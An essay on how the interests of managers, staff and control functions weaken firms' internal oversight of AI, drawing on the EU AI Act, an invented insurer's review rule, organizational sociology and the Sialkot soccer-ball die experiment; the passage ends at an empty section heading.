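# How Internal Company Politics Shapes AI Oversight in Practice

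## What AI oversight inside a firm consists of, and who can weaken it

AI oversight inside a firm is the set of controls the firm places on its own use of AI. Companies write controls for chatbots that help staff with letters, models that score loan applicants and, increasingly, agents that carry out whole tasks alone. The controls usually begin as a policy that executives sign. Whether anyone follows the policy depends on managers, employees, unions and control staff (compliance, legal, security, internal audit), whose pay, status, workload or jobs it may affect.

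These people respond with organizational politics, which is the use of information, discretion, alliances and delay to protect or advance one's own interests inside an organization. Sociologists and economists have studied it for about seventy years, mostly in factories, offices and public agencies, and much of what they found seems to apply to AI.

The controls themselves come down to six:

- Approval: someone must agree before a team buys, builds or deploys an AI system.
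- Usage rules, which set out the tools employees may use, for which tasks and with which data.
- Human review, a required check by a person before an AI output takes effect.
- Monitoring, through logs, samples and error counts, of how the system and its users behave over time.
- Incident reporting: a duty to tell someone when the system goes wrong.
- The power to stop a system, in the hands of a person whom everyone can name.

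European law makes several of these controls mandatory for firms that use AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Obligations on deployers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists duties that include monitoring the system, suspending it when it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, reporting serious incidents, and assigning oversight to trained people. The controls depend on one another. For example, being able to stop a system does little good if the people who see its errors have reasons not to report them.

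### One rule, from the board to the desk

Suppose an insurer's board adopts a rule that a person must check every AI-drafted claim decision. The insurer is invented, but the steps are ordinary.

The directors can weaken the rule on the day they pass it by not funding it. If the software drafts 2,000 decisions a day and a proper check takes six minutes, checking them all takes 200 hours a day, or about 27 full-time staff. Ten people would have a little over two minutes for each draft.

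Compliance and legal staff then have to turn the board's sentence into a procedure. They must settle, for example, whether a letter asking for more documents or a payout of 80 euros counts as a "decision". The claims director will probably argue for exempting small payouts, and may well be right that checking them wastes effort. But if small payouts make up most of the volume, the exemption removes most of the checking without changing the board's wording.

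The IT department or an outside vendor builds the screen that reviewers use for the check. It can delay the work by putting other jobs first. It also makes choices that look merely technical, such as whether the reviewer sees the claimant's file or only the draft, and whether rejecting a draft takes one click or a form with ten fields.

Below that, the claims director sets output targets, and a team leader decides what happens in the week after a storm, when the backlog triples. The team leader can weaken the check just by saying nothing when claims handlers approve drafts in batches. A handler can also approve a draft without reading it, and the log will show the same name and time as if they had read it.

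Internal audit could catch this. Its staff can easily confirm that each decision has a reviewer's name on it, or they can redo a sample of the decisions, which takes much more work and embarrasses colleagues.

A rule can be weakened along this path without anyone opposing it, because people interpret it differently depending on their position in the firm. In *Governing Inside the Organization*, Gray and Silbey used ethnographic data on safety practices at several sites to study how people in organizations interpret regulation, looking at differences in their position, expertise and autonomy.

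### Self-interest, knowledge, or both

Much of this is lawful and normal, and some of it improves the result. People resist a system or a rule because it threatens them, because they know something the executives don't, or for both reasons, and an outsider often can't tell which.

The *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026*, a report by the consultancy Deloitte China and a research center at the University of Hong Kong, describes several cases in which people resisted AI for different reasons. By the report's account, the leaders of one translation department hesitated to automate out of self-interest, because automation would have cut their headcount, bonuses and prestige. The motive is less clear at an audit firm that dropped many of its planned AI uses after auditors and clients objected, citing regulatory risk. Auditors have an interest in protecting their work, but they also know more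 than most people about regulatory risk in audits.

At a large insurer, employees looked for faults in AI systems and demanded a level of accuracy that Deloitte and HKU call unrealistic. Deployment slowed and costs rose. Their report treats the employees' behavior as resistance driven by fear of replacement. It may have been, but looking for faults is also a human reviewer's job. Whatever the employees' motives, independent studies and outside audits helped to settle what standard was reasonable by comparing AI output with human output.

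Dingdong Maicai, a Chinese online grocer, had an AI system that traced each customer complaint to one department. If fruit arrived spoiled, the system put the whole blame on purchasing, storage or delivery. Department heads complained. They had an interest in keeping blame vague, but their complaint had merit because the system ignored cases where several departments shared the fault. The company gave the final judgment back to people, so internal politics led to a human check that the original design had lacked.

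### Who really decides

As a firm's board delegates work down to individual employees, the right to make a decision becomes separated from control over it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call these formal and real authority, and present an economic model of how one person can hold the first while another holds the second.

In the model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one project from several that look alike at first. Each can spend effort to find out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. If the superior succeeds, she takes the project she likes best, worth B to her. If she fails and he succeeds, he proposes the project *he* likes best and she accepts it, because on average it is still worth αB to her. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests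 agree. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is what it costs her to look into the matter herself.

In this model, rubber-stamping is sensible because an uninformed superior who overruled her subordinate would probably pick something worse. She investigates until the cost of a little more certainty equals B(1 − eα). That amount shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed (e) and better disposed (α), so she gains less from checking him.

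A subordinate has real authority when he is informed and his superior is not. This happens with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that she is informed and e is the probability that he is. If he is informed about 90% of decisions and she about half, he has real authority over 45% of them. If she is so busy that she is informed about only a fifth, his share rises to 72%, even though the rules about who decides haven't changed. Overload is one of several causes of this shift that Aghion and Tirole examine. Others include urgency and splitting control among several superiors who must all agree before they step in.

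They see some benefit in the loss of control, because subordinates with real authority show more initiative. They also find that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from his superior's may tell her less when she has the formal right to overrule him. A team leader who knows that people are skipping checks is in roughly the same position with the board.

The insurer has this structure twice over. The board has formal authority over claims handling, and the claims department knows how it works. At the desk, the handler has formal authority over each draft, and if the software is usually right and time is short, investigating hardly pays. (The software has no career to advance. The interests behind the draft are those of the people who configured it and who answer for the output targets.)

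The model is theoretical and contains no data on firms. It also assumes that the superior always knows when she is uninformed, which seems optimistic for AI oversight. A board that receives a monthly figure of "100% of decisions reviewed" may wrongly believe it is informed.

### Rules for display

Sociologists have had an explanation since the 1970s, based partly on studies of schools and hospitals, for why a board would be content with such a figure. Organizations gain outside support by having the departments, credentials and procedures that outsiders expect. These structures often fit the daily work badly, and if managers inspected closely, they would mainly document the poor fit. So they inspect lightly, leave staff to sort out the work among themselves, and keep the structures in place. Sociologists call the resulting gap between the policy an organization displays and what its members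 do "decoupling".

Decoupling can occur without deceit. People largely act in good faith and assume that their colleagues are doing their part, and staff may work hard outside the official procedure to get a decent result. But the review rule benefits the insurer as soon as the firm can show it to a regulator or a worried customer, even before anyone has reviewed anything. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a small-scale example in which firms that need to document human oversight point to an organizational chart and assume that it will be enough.

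### Three kinds of rule in a gypsum plant

Some rules do govern what people do, and the sociologist Alvin Gouldner tried to work out which ones. Between 1948 and 1951 he studied a General Gypsum Company plant made up of a mine and a factory. In *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), he sorted the plant's rules by who supported them. Burawoy (1982) retells the main examples in *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology*.

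People at the plant observed the no-smoking rule only when the safety inspector came round. Gouldner called this mock bureaucracy, where a rule exists on paper but neither side enforces or obeys it. He called the safety rules representative bureaucracy, because managers and workers had agreed on them and both wanted them kept. The rule against absenteeism was management's alone and backed by penalties, which he called punishment-centered bureaucracy. The miners underground resisted it successfully. Gouldner attributed their success to their beliefs about their work, their solidarity, and the danger, which made resistance seem legitimate. Burawoy adds that mining is unpredictable and needs flexible organization, and that the miners seem to have earned group piece rates.

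Adler and Borys (1996) explain in *Two Types of Bureaucracy* that a rule's type depends on whose interests it serves in the matter it governs. They also connect mock rules with the research on decoupling.

The insurer's review rule could become any of these, and it could differ from floor to floor. If handlers click through drafts all year and slow down only when the auditors visit, they are treating it like the no-smoking rule. If they think the check protects claimants, and perhaps their own jobs, they will defend it against a manager in a hurry. If management uses the review log mainly to find and discipline slow or careless individuals, it should expect handlers to respond much as the miners did.

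Burawoy argues that workers and managers can agree on safety, but he doubts that their agreement can extend to who controls the organization of work or what counts as a fair day's work. The same limit probably applies to AI review. A handler and a director may both want drafts checked and still disagree about how many a person should check in an hour.

Burawoy also questions Gouldner's account of why the plant turned strict. The plant had been lenient under a manager known as Old Doug, but his successor, Peel, brought in formal discipline and closer supervision. Gouldner emphasized this change of manager. But the plant had changed managers six times in 24 years, and only the last change threatened the old leniency. That change coincided with $1.5 million of new machinery, stiffer competition and higher unemployment, which weakened the workers' position. If Burawoy is right, how strictly a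 firm enforces a rule can change with its market, even when the rule's wording stays the same.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent attempt to write human oversight into law. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, high-risk systems must be designed so that the people overseeing them can spot anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

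Article 26 concerns the deployer, meaning the firm that uses the system. Its second paragraph, as the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives it, tells deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". (Another paragraph obliges employers to inform workers and their representatives before they use such a system at work.)

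A firm can grant formal "authority" in a job description, but real authority takes information and time. The word "support" might cover both, but the text sets no staffing level, and paragraph 3 of *Article 26* leaves the deployer free to organize its own resources. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, finds that responsibility for countering over-reliance is unevenly split between the companies that provide AI systems and those that deploy them. It argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. The insurer's output targets are an example of such context.

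None of this binds anyone yet. The obligations for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. Both articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. A high-risk system already in use before its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Private firms therefore have some reason to put systems into use before these dates and to avoid significant design changes afterwards.

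The Act may also not apply to the claims rule. Annex III's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. IAPP lists insurance claims routing among the uses that a firm needs to classify carefully, in an approved written note. Someone inside the firm has to write that note, and classifying the use as not high-risk saves a lot of work.

### What executives report, and what they cannot see

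Executives seem to know that their organizations get in the way. *Overcoming the Organizational Barriers to AI Adoption* (Li, Zhu and Hua, 2025) draws on a survey of more than 100 top executives and over two dozen interviews. About 45% said that returns on AI had fallen below expectations, and 10% said that returns had exceeded them. In the full results, which Deloitte and HKU published in January 2026, 50% named organizational and cultural barriers as obstacles, 47% named execution problems, and 39% named technical barriers.

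The order is suggestive, but the survey is weak evidence. The respondents came from mainland China and Hong Kong, and 70% of them were chief executives or heads of technology or information. With around a hundred answers, each percentage would have a margin of error of about ten points even if the sample were random. Other surveys also rank the barriers differently. McKinsey's *Building the AI-powered organization*, which draws on more than 10,000 leaders in 15 countries, lists regulatory, ethical and legal concerns first among the top barriers, ahead of change management and silos.

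A larger problem is that Li and colleagues asked about disappointing returns, and a firm can earn good returns without overseeing its AI. In their survey, 26% of the executives named risk and compliance issues as one of the barriers, but some of those issues may have been oversight working as intended.

Executives are also poor judges of what happens among frontline staff. An executive whose plan meets opposition can blame a "resistant culture" whether the opposition comes from the translation managers guarding their bonuses or from an auditor with a sound objection. Business Report's *How leaders can gauge their team’s attitude for AI* summarizes a survey that asked executives and lower-level staff similar questions. It found that 76% of executives said employees were enthusiastic about adopting AI, and 31% of frontline employees agreed. It also found that 80% of executives said employees'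 views shape decisions about AI, compared with 27% of staff without managerial duties.

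## How workers and managers have blocked earlier technologies

The best-known cases of workers resisting a technology involve skilled craftsmen whose trade a machine was about to make worthless. Most AI controls impose smaller losses, such as a few minutes per task, some output or some influence. Losses of that size can still stop a technology, and the best evidence comes from soccer-ball factories in Pakistan, where nobody's job was at risk.

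### A better way to cut pentagons

About 135 firms in Sialkot make some 30 million soccer balls a year. A standard ball has 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels. To stamp them out, a cutter places a metal die by hand on a sheet of artificial leather and brings a hydraulic press down on it. Hexagons fit together without gaps, so he wastes only about 8% of the sheet. Pentagons leave gaps, and with the usual die even an experienced cutter wasted 20 to 24%.

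Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, describe a die they invented for cutting pentagons. Neighboring pentagons share half an edge instead of a whole one, so a cutter can get about 272 from a sheet instead of about 250. At the median firm, this cuts the material cost of a pentagon by 6.76% and total costs by roughly 1%, in an industry where profit margins are about 8%. Even after paying cutters for the extra time, the median firm would save about $413 a month. If it got the die free, it would recover its other switching costs in about 22 days.

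In May 2012 the researchers gave the die, a blueprint and a 30-minute demonstration to 35 randomly chosen firms. Another 18 firms got $300 in cash and 79 got nothing. The researchers expected the 35 to adopt quickly and planned to study how the die spread to the rest. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 firms and one of the 79 had made more than 1,000 balls with it.

### What the die cost the cutters

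More than 90% of the firms paid their cutters by the piece, so a cutter would lose pay if he worked more slowly and would get none of the money saved on material. The new die needs more careful placing, and in later tests cutters took an average of 2 minutes 52 seconds per sheet, against a typical 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old one. Since each sheet also yields more pentagons, the time per pentagon rises by about 17%. If pentagons take up a third of cutting time, as Atkin and colleagues assume, a cutter at that speed needs about 6% longer per ball and earns about 5% less per hour. But he couldn't know this in advance, and if he feared that each pentagon would take twice as long, he would have expected to lose a quarter of his hourly pay.

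Owners could have made up the cutters' loss cheaply, because cutting labor is less than 1% of the cost of a ball. Even if the die doubled the cutting time, paying for the extra time would add about 0.15% to the median firm's costs, while the die would save 0.98% in material. One owner said he paid his cutter an extra 100 rupees a day, about a dollar, but hardly anyone else changed what they paid. Only one of the 79 firms adopted the die, eventually buying 40 of them. That firm already paid a monthly salary plus a performance bonus, but it is also one of the largest in Sialkot, so pay may not be the only reason it adopted the die.

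When the researchers asked 18 of the firms why they weren't using the die, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to work with it. Some owners were also misinformed about what it could do. One owner told the researchers that it gave only two to four extra pentagons per sheet, but his cutter told them privately that he could get 10 to 12. When the owner came in and asked, the cutter answered, "only 2 to 4 extra panels". The owner then had him cut a sheet, and he got 275 pentagons. The firm later adopted the die.

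That evidence comes from one factory, but a later survey is consistent with it. Ten owners recalled asking their head cutter whether to adopt the technology. All three who heard a recommendation in favor adopted it, and four of the six who heard one against did not. However, owners may have remembered the advice in a way that suited their decision.

In 1994 firms began to use an earlier die that cut two pentagons at a time, which made cutters faster but apparently saved no material. All 14 owners who could recall the timing had adopted it within six months, and 23 of 24 owners said their cutters had not resisted it. Cutters paid by the piece gained from that die but stood to lose from the new one.

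### A month's pay for a demonstration

In September 2013 the researchers tested whether the cutters' incentives were the obstacle. They randomly split the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business into two groups. Sixteen firms got a reminder and the offer of another demonstration. The other 15 got the same, but the researchers also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered bonuses of $150 to one cutter and $120 to one printer, about a month's earnings for each. Printers had to adapt their work slightly to the new die. To earn the bonuses, the workers had to show the owner within a month that the cutter could cut 272 pentagons in three minutes with the die and that the printer could print its panels.

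Each group contained 13 firms that had not yet adopted. In the bonus group, eight accepted the offer and five adopted within six months. No firm in the comparison group adopted in that time, though one did in the following six months. One cutter who turned the bonus down said it was not worth "all the tensions in future", because the owner would not pay him for the extra panels.

Only five of the 26 firms adopted. If the bonus had made no difference and the same five would have adopted anyway, the chance of all five landing in the bonus group would be about 2%. Atkin and colleagues checked this more carefully by calculating the effect for every possible way of dividing the firms, nearly 26 million in all. None produced a larger effect than the real division. About a year after the experiment, with the late adopter counted, roughly 6% of the divisions produced a larger effect.

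The size of the effect is much less certain. The offer raised a firm's chance of adopting by an estimated 32 percentage points, with a standard error of 12, so the true figure could plausibly be below 10 or above 50.

The money probably did more than cover some hidden cost of switching. The researchers paid $320 per firm, including $50 to the owner for overheads. If hidden costs had been large enough to outweigh such savings, $320 should have persuaded very few firms to switch. In simulations based on the hidden-cost explanation, the payment raised adoption by only 1 to 10 percentage points, unless owners had thought there was almost no chance that the die worked.

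Owners in the bonus group were also told why their cutters might mislead them, and then watched a test, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the warning. It does support the broader claim that the conflict between owner and cutter was holding back adoption of the die.

### Why an owner listens to a biased adviser

The owners knew how they paid their cutters, so it is odd that they believed what the cutters told them. It is also odd that so few owners offered to share the savings. In the online appendix to their article, Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2016) explain both with a model of strategic communication, in which an informed person with a stake in the decision advises an uninformed one.

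Events in the model happen in a fixed order:

1. The owner sets the piece rate.
2. The cutter learns what kind of die the new one is. The owner does not.
3. The cutter gives the owner his opinion, which may be false.
4. The owner decides whether to adopt.
5. The cutter works, and the owner finally sees what the die does to costs.

The cutter also chooses how hard to work. At the effort level that is best for him, his payoff is β²s²/2, where β is the piece rate and s is the speed of the die. The cost of material doesn't affect his payoff, so with the piece rate fixed, he always prefers the faster die.

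This simplified example uses invented numbers. The new die is one of three kinds, and gains and losses are in dollars per month compared with keeping the old die.

| Kind of die | Chance, in the owner's view | Owner | Cutter, usual pay | Cutter, with a $30 bonus if material costs fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dud (slower, saves nothing) | 70% | −200 | −12 | −12 |
| Saver (slower, saves material) | 10% | +400 | −12 | +18 |
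| Fast (faster, saves nothing) | 20% | +100 | +15 | +15 |

Without advice, an owner would expect adopting the new die to lose $80 a month (0.7 × (−200) + 0.1 × 400 + 0.2 × 100 = −80), and would keep the old one.

If the cutter always told the truth, the owner would adopt a saver and the cutter would lose $12 a month. The cutter does better by calling the saver a dud, so the owner can't rely on his honesty.

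The owner still gains by listening, because he and the cutter agree about duds and fast dies. The cutter praises only fast dies, so the owner should adopt any die he praises. A die he criticizes is either a dud or a saver, and seven times out of eight it is a dud. Adopting a criticized die would bring an average of (0.7 × (−200) + 0.1 × 400) / 0.8 = −$125, so the owner rejects it. Following the advice is worth 0.2 × 100 = $20 a month on average, which is better than ignoring it, but the owner turns down every saver. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the owner has formal authority and the cutter has real authority.

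The last column of the table shows how pay can make the cutter honest. The owner promises him $30 a month if material costs fall. He now gains $18 from a saver, so he recommends it. He still loses $12 from a dud, which saves no material and so earns him no bonus, and he warns against it. The owner's expected gain rises from $20 to $20 + 0.1 × ($400 − $30) = $57.

The bonus has to depend on the savings. If the owner paid the cutter $30 for any new die adopted, the cutter would gain $18 even if the die saved nothing, so he would praise every new die.

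As for why owners don't offer such a bonus, changing how people are paid has a cost of its own, which the model calls G. The change is worth making only if

ρ · Δ > G,

where ρ is the chance that the die is a saver and Δ is what the owner then gains after paying the bonus. In the example ρ · Δ is 0.1 × 370 = $37 a month. An owner who put the chance at 1% would expect $3.70 and might reasonably not bother. When the researchers asked 18 owners why they had offered no incentive, six said workers would then expect extra pay for other tasks, and three hadn't thought of it. The cutters didn't raise the matter either. Eleven of 14 head cutters said it was not their place to make suggestions about pay.

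In the model, the cutter has perfect knowledge of the die, which Atkin and colleagues call an extreme assumption. Real cutters were unsure how slow they would be with it in the long run, so some of what they told owners may have been honest worry.

### An accounting system that moved information to headquarters

Managers and professionals may resist a system even when it does not affect their pay, because they lose exclusive access to information. *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation* (Markus, 1980) examined resistance to management information systems, the computer systems that companies were then introducing to collect and report business data. One of its cases was a financial reporting system in a large company with several divisions.

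Before the system arrived, accountants in each division kept their own records of transactions and sent summaries to headquarters. This gave them some say over what headquarters saw and when. The new system put the transactions into a central database that corporate accountants could view directly. Corporate accountants liked the system, but divisional accountants resisted it. At least one division continued to keep its old ledgers alongside the new system, although this meant extra work.

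In the version she published in 1983, Markus compared three explanations of such resistance. In the first, people resist because of their own traits, such as a dislike of change or computers. If so, the same individuals should resist whatever their position, and the company can train or replace them. In the second, people resist because the system has faults, such as being slow or awkward to use. If so, everyone who has to use it should complain, and the complaints should stop once engineers fix the faults.

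The third explanation is that resistance comes from the way a system's features interact with the organization around it, including who holds power there. If so, people who lose power would resist the same software that people who gain power are content with. Replacing the people in the divisional posts would not help much, because their successors would have the same things to lose. This explanation best fits the split between divisional and corporate accountants, and Markus concluded that it is the most useful of the three for people who introduce systems.

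Her 1980 paper also discusses the idea that users resisted because they had too little say in the design. Consulting users is a popular remedy and probably helps when a system is clumsy. It is less likely to win over a divisional accountant if the system is meant to let headquarters see the accounts without asking.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Sialkot because it comes from case studies, and nobody assigned the system to some divisions at random. The idea of "power" is also so flexible that, after a system fails, an observer can nearly always find someone who lost influence because of it. The interaction explanation is more convincing when someone names the likely losers before the rollout and then checks whether they are the ones who resist.

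The case is still close to AI oversight because a financial reporting system is a means of control. *Power and the Design and Implementation of Accounting and Control Systems* (Markus and Pfeffer, 1981) observes that people often resist such systems and that the systems often fail outright.

### How far this carries over to AI oversight

Human review of AI decisions can create the same conflict of interest as the die. If an insurer wants a person to check every AI-drafted claim decision, a handler judged by the number of claims closed loses time on each check, while the benefit goes to claimants and the company. Like the factory owner, a board that asks handlers whether the check is worth doing is relying on people with a stake in the answer. Handlers who say the check never finds anything may be right, or they may want the time back. Those who fear that AI will replace them have the opposite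 incentive and may exaggerate its errors. Their managers may also have a stake, such as protecting headcount or a reputation for moving fast.

Monitoring is closer to the accounting system, because detailed logs let headquarters see what a team leader used to summarize. Markus's account suggests that team leaders will object to the logs even if keeping them takes no work.

The economist Amit Khandelwal, who helped run the Sialkot experiment, thinks the problem is common well beyond soccer balls. In Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics*, he suggests that firms wanting truthful reports about new technologies may need to let workers share in the benefits. This is harder to do with AI controls, mainly because their benefits are hard to see.

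An owner could learn what the die was worth within three minutes by counting pentagons. The benefit of a safety control is harder to see because it is usually a harm that didn't happen. Suppose review stops one seriously wrong decision in every 10,000 drafts, and a handler checks 40 drafts a day. Over 250 working days, she will catch about one such error. If she catches none, the software may be good, she may have been lucky, or she may have missed an error. A company would therefore have almost no evidence on which to base a bonus that depends on the control's revealed value.

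A firm will then be tempted to reward something it can count, such as completed reviews. But a handler can earn that reward by clicking "approve", so this repeats the mistake of paying the cutter for adopting any die. Planting known errors in the drafts and rewarding handlers who find them would come closer to counting the cutter's pentagons. That would measure the handlers' attention, but the board still wouldn't know whether real errors are frequent enough to justify the check.

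Review also slows employees for longer than the new dies slowed cutters. Cutters needed time to learn, but afterwards they were probably only slightly slower than before, so a single month's pay could outweigh their loss. Review takes as long in its third year as in its first month, so the insurer would have to permanently lower output targets or employ more people. It would also find use harder to verify, because an employee can appear to use a system while working as before, whereas the researchers could trace every new die that a firm bought from the city's six diemakers.

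The factory owner would have kept the savings, so he had good reason to act on an honest report. By contrast, much of the benefit of AI oversight goes to people outside the firm, such as the claimant who would otherwise have received a wrong refusal. Executives who mainly need a rule to show to a regulator may not want to hear that handlers are skipping it. Changing the handlers' pay won't help much if the people they report to don't want honest reports.

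Finally, Atkin and colleagues could show that the die was worth adopting for nearly every firm. They knew the cutter was understating its value because they had counted the pentagons he cut. Few companies have comparable figures for an AI control, and some controls surely cost more than the losses they prevent. A claims handler who calls a check useless may be right, and her employer usually has no data to test her claim.

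## Why middle managers enforce some AI controls and ignore others

A claims handler who thinks a check is useless will probably complain to her team leader or department head, if she complains to anyone. These middle managers answer to executives for results and direct the people who do the work. They decide whether a late project waits for approval, whether reviewers get time to read, and whether staff report an odd result as an incident or sort it out quietly. Executives see few of these decisions, so managers have considerable authority over AI oversight in practice, even where they had no formal say in the rules.

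### A tool and its controls affect a manager differently

A manager's interests in an AI tool differ from their interests in the controls on it. Executives and consultants tend to sort managers by whether they are for or against AI, which is too crude for oversight because it misses this difference.

An AI deployment can change a middle manager's headcount, budget, discretion and status. If software does the work of ten of her 40 staff, she may lose those posts, along with some pay and prestige, as the heads of the translation department in the Deloitte-HKU report feared. She may gain a project budget or lose one to the IT department. She has less discretion if the system settles questions that staff used to bring to her. Her status could rise or fall, since leading a visible AI project helps a career and overseeing a department that needs little management probably doesn't.

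AI controls slow a middle manager's work, since an approval may take three weeks and someone has to fill in the forms. They also give her some protection from blame, because if the system goes wrong she can show that she followed the procedure and that other people signed off.

Managers' interests in an AI tool and in its controls can combine in any way. A head of underwriting who fears for her team's jobs may fight a pricing model and, if she loses, insist on strict human review of its output because review gives her underwriters work. A sales director who needs a similar tool to meet his quarterly target may push it through and treat the privacy assessment as a formality. Some managers also tolerate tools that the firm never approved. An executive who sees the head of underwriting as a resister and the sales director as a champion will misjudge which of them is enforcing the controls. But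 the head of underwriting's insistence on review isn't evidence that the model needs it.

### When enforcing a control pays

For a manager who cares only about her own department's results, enforcing a control pays when

s · Δp · L > d · C.

Here L is the loss the control guards against, Δp is how much the control reduces the chance of that loss, and C is the cost of the delay it causes. Her department bears a share s of the loss and a share d of the delay. The firm as a whole gains from the control whenever Δp · L is greater than C.

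Suppose, with invented numbers, that a control costs $20,000 in delay and cuts the chance of a $5 million loss by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $50,000 to the firm on average, so the firm comes out $30,000 ahead. But the manager's department bears the whole delay and would bear only a tenth of the loss, with the rest falling on other departments and the shareholders. Enforcing the control would cost her department $20,000 for a benefit of $5,000, so she skips it. Her department would gain from enforcing it only if it bore more than 40% of the loss. The cutters in Sialkot were in a similar position.

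A firm can change this result in several ways.

| What the firm changes | Benefit to the manager | Cost to the manager | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5,000 | $20,000 | She skips the control |
| It moves her deadline, so that her department bears only a fifth of the delay | $5,000 | $4,000 | She enforces it |
| It pays a $16,000 bonus for a check done properly | $21,000 | $20,000 | She enforces it |
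| Auditors catch one skipped check in ten, with a $100,000 penalty | $15,000 | $20,000 | She skips it |
| Auditors catch one skipped check in four, with the same penalty | $30,000 | $20,000 | She enforces it |
| It raises her department's share of the loss to half | $25,000 | $20,000 | She enforces it |

Moving the deadline costs the firm the least of these options, because the delay happens anyway and the firm only stops holding it against her. The bonus would use up about half of the firm's $30,000 gain, and it works only if someone can tell a proper check from one that was just clicked through. Bonuses that firms already pay often discourage managers from enforcing controls. If the manager gets $10,000 for launching before the end of the quarter and the control would make her miss the date, her cost of enforcing it rises to $30,000. A target for how much her staff use AI could have a similar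 effect.

The audit rows assume that auditors can recognize a skipped check. If they only look for a signature, the manager will make sure there is one, which takes a minute.

Protection from blame can matter more than any of this. In the example so far, a loss hurts the manager equally whether or not she followed the rule. But after a real loss, a firm usually asks first whether she did. Suppose the chance of the $5 million loss is 5% without the control and 4% with it, and the firm charges her department its tenth of the loss only if she skipped the control. Skipping it then exposes her to a 5% chance of losing $500,000, an average of $25,000. Enforcing it costs $20,000 and exposes her to no share of the loss, so she enforces it.

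A manager who enforces a control to protect herself from blame would enforce it even if it did nothing to reduce a 5% chance of a loss, because it would protect her just as well. Fear of blame can therefore lead managers to enforce useless controls as faithfully as good ones. It may also discourage them from reporting incidents, since a report proves that they knew about a problem.

Personal liability, where the firm or a court pursues the manager herself, is limited by how much she can lose. Suppose that losing her job would cost her $300,000 and that she faces no other penalty. A control that cuts the chance of a $5 million loss by one percentage point is worth $50,000 to the firm and $3,000 to her. A control that cuts the chance of a $50 million loss by a tenth of a point is also worth $50,000 to the firm, but only $300 to her, because her own loss is still $300,000. Liability therefore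 gives her the least reason to care about rare disasters, which many AI controls exist to prevent. She may also have moved to another post by the time the loss appears.

If the condition is roughly right, we would expect managers to enforce quick controls that prevent trouble in their own department, such as a check that stops wrong invoices from reaching their customers. We would expect them to neglect slow controls that mostly benefit other people, such as testing whether a hiring model disadvantages some applicants. No study seems to have tested this prediction directly. The condition also leaves out conscience, habit and professional pride, and many managers follow a rule because they think it is right.

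### Tools that shrink the approver's own job

Many managers also have a say in whether the firm adopts the tool at all. Das Narayandas and Shunyuan Zhang of Harvard Business School examine managers in this position in *Selling Self-Disruptive Technologies*, a February 2026 working paper summarized in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Manager's AI Dilemma*. Theories of technology adoption usually treat the person who approves a purchase as a neutral agent of the firm, but Narayandas and Zhang consider tools for which this assumption is least plausible. They call a technology self-disruptive if it improves the organization's performance but erodes the authority, discretion or legitimacy of the role that has to approve it.

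They describe three threats to that role, and in HCAMag's *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over* they illustrate them mostly with recruiters:

- Role compression: the work shifts from deciding to monitoring. A recruiter keeps the title and the salary, but the software builds the shortlist and runs the first evaluation, and she begins to wonder what her expertise is for.
- Control shift: the decision itself moves elsewhere, to an algorithm or a central analytics team. The recruiter used to pick the top candidates, and now the system ranks them.
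- Span erosion: the manager keeps her title and her decisions but has less influence over people, budgets or processes. Zhang's example is a manager who comes into a decision only when the system flags a problem.

Narayandas and Zhang argue that these threats can outweigh a strong business case. A procurement manager might delay a tool that clearly cuts costs if it centralizes the decisions that gave her influence. Or she might approve and praise the tool but change nothing, which they call symbolic adoption.

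Narayandas and Zhang propose changing the manager's job along with the technology, so that she can approve it without harming her own interests. The firm would redefine her role around harder judgments, let her override the system, and present the tool as an aid to her analysis. It would also make a credible commitment to move people into new work, and a senior executive would back the change and take over some of the accountability. Narayandas and Zhang think these measures work only together. A manager who can overrule the software but has nothing else left to do still feels useless, and Zhang told HCAMag that a new title alone does nothing.

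The paper is theoretical. It offers a classification and a set of proposals but doesn't measure how often managers block tools for these reasons or whether the five measures help. Narayandas says that a threatened person's reaction is "not an economic decision", but the threats include the loss of budgets, staff and future opportunities, which are economic losses. A firm could test whether managers resist mainly for economic reasons or because their identity is threatened by guaranteeing their pay and posts. If identity were the main cause, the resistance would continue despite the guarantee.

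The right to override, which is part of the remedy, is also a standard AI control. A firm that grants it to win a manager's approval has little reason to check whether she has the time and information to use it well. Zhang's example of span erosion, calling in a person only when the system flags a problem, is also a common way to organize human review, so a manager may resent the control as much as the tool.

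How far such resistance gets may depend on the firm's market position. *Internal Disagreement and Disruptive Technologies* describes an unpublished model by Dow and Perotti (2013) in which market leaders have a cushion that lets internal groups make a change costly. Executives who expect this may never attempt the change. By this logic, managers at a dominant insurer could delay a new tool for longer than managers at a struggling insurer.

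### How managers react to news of job losses

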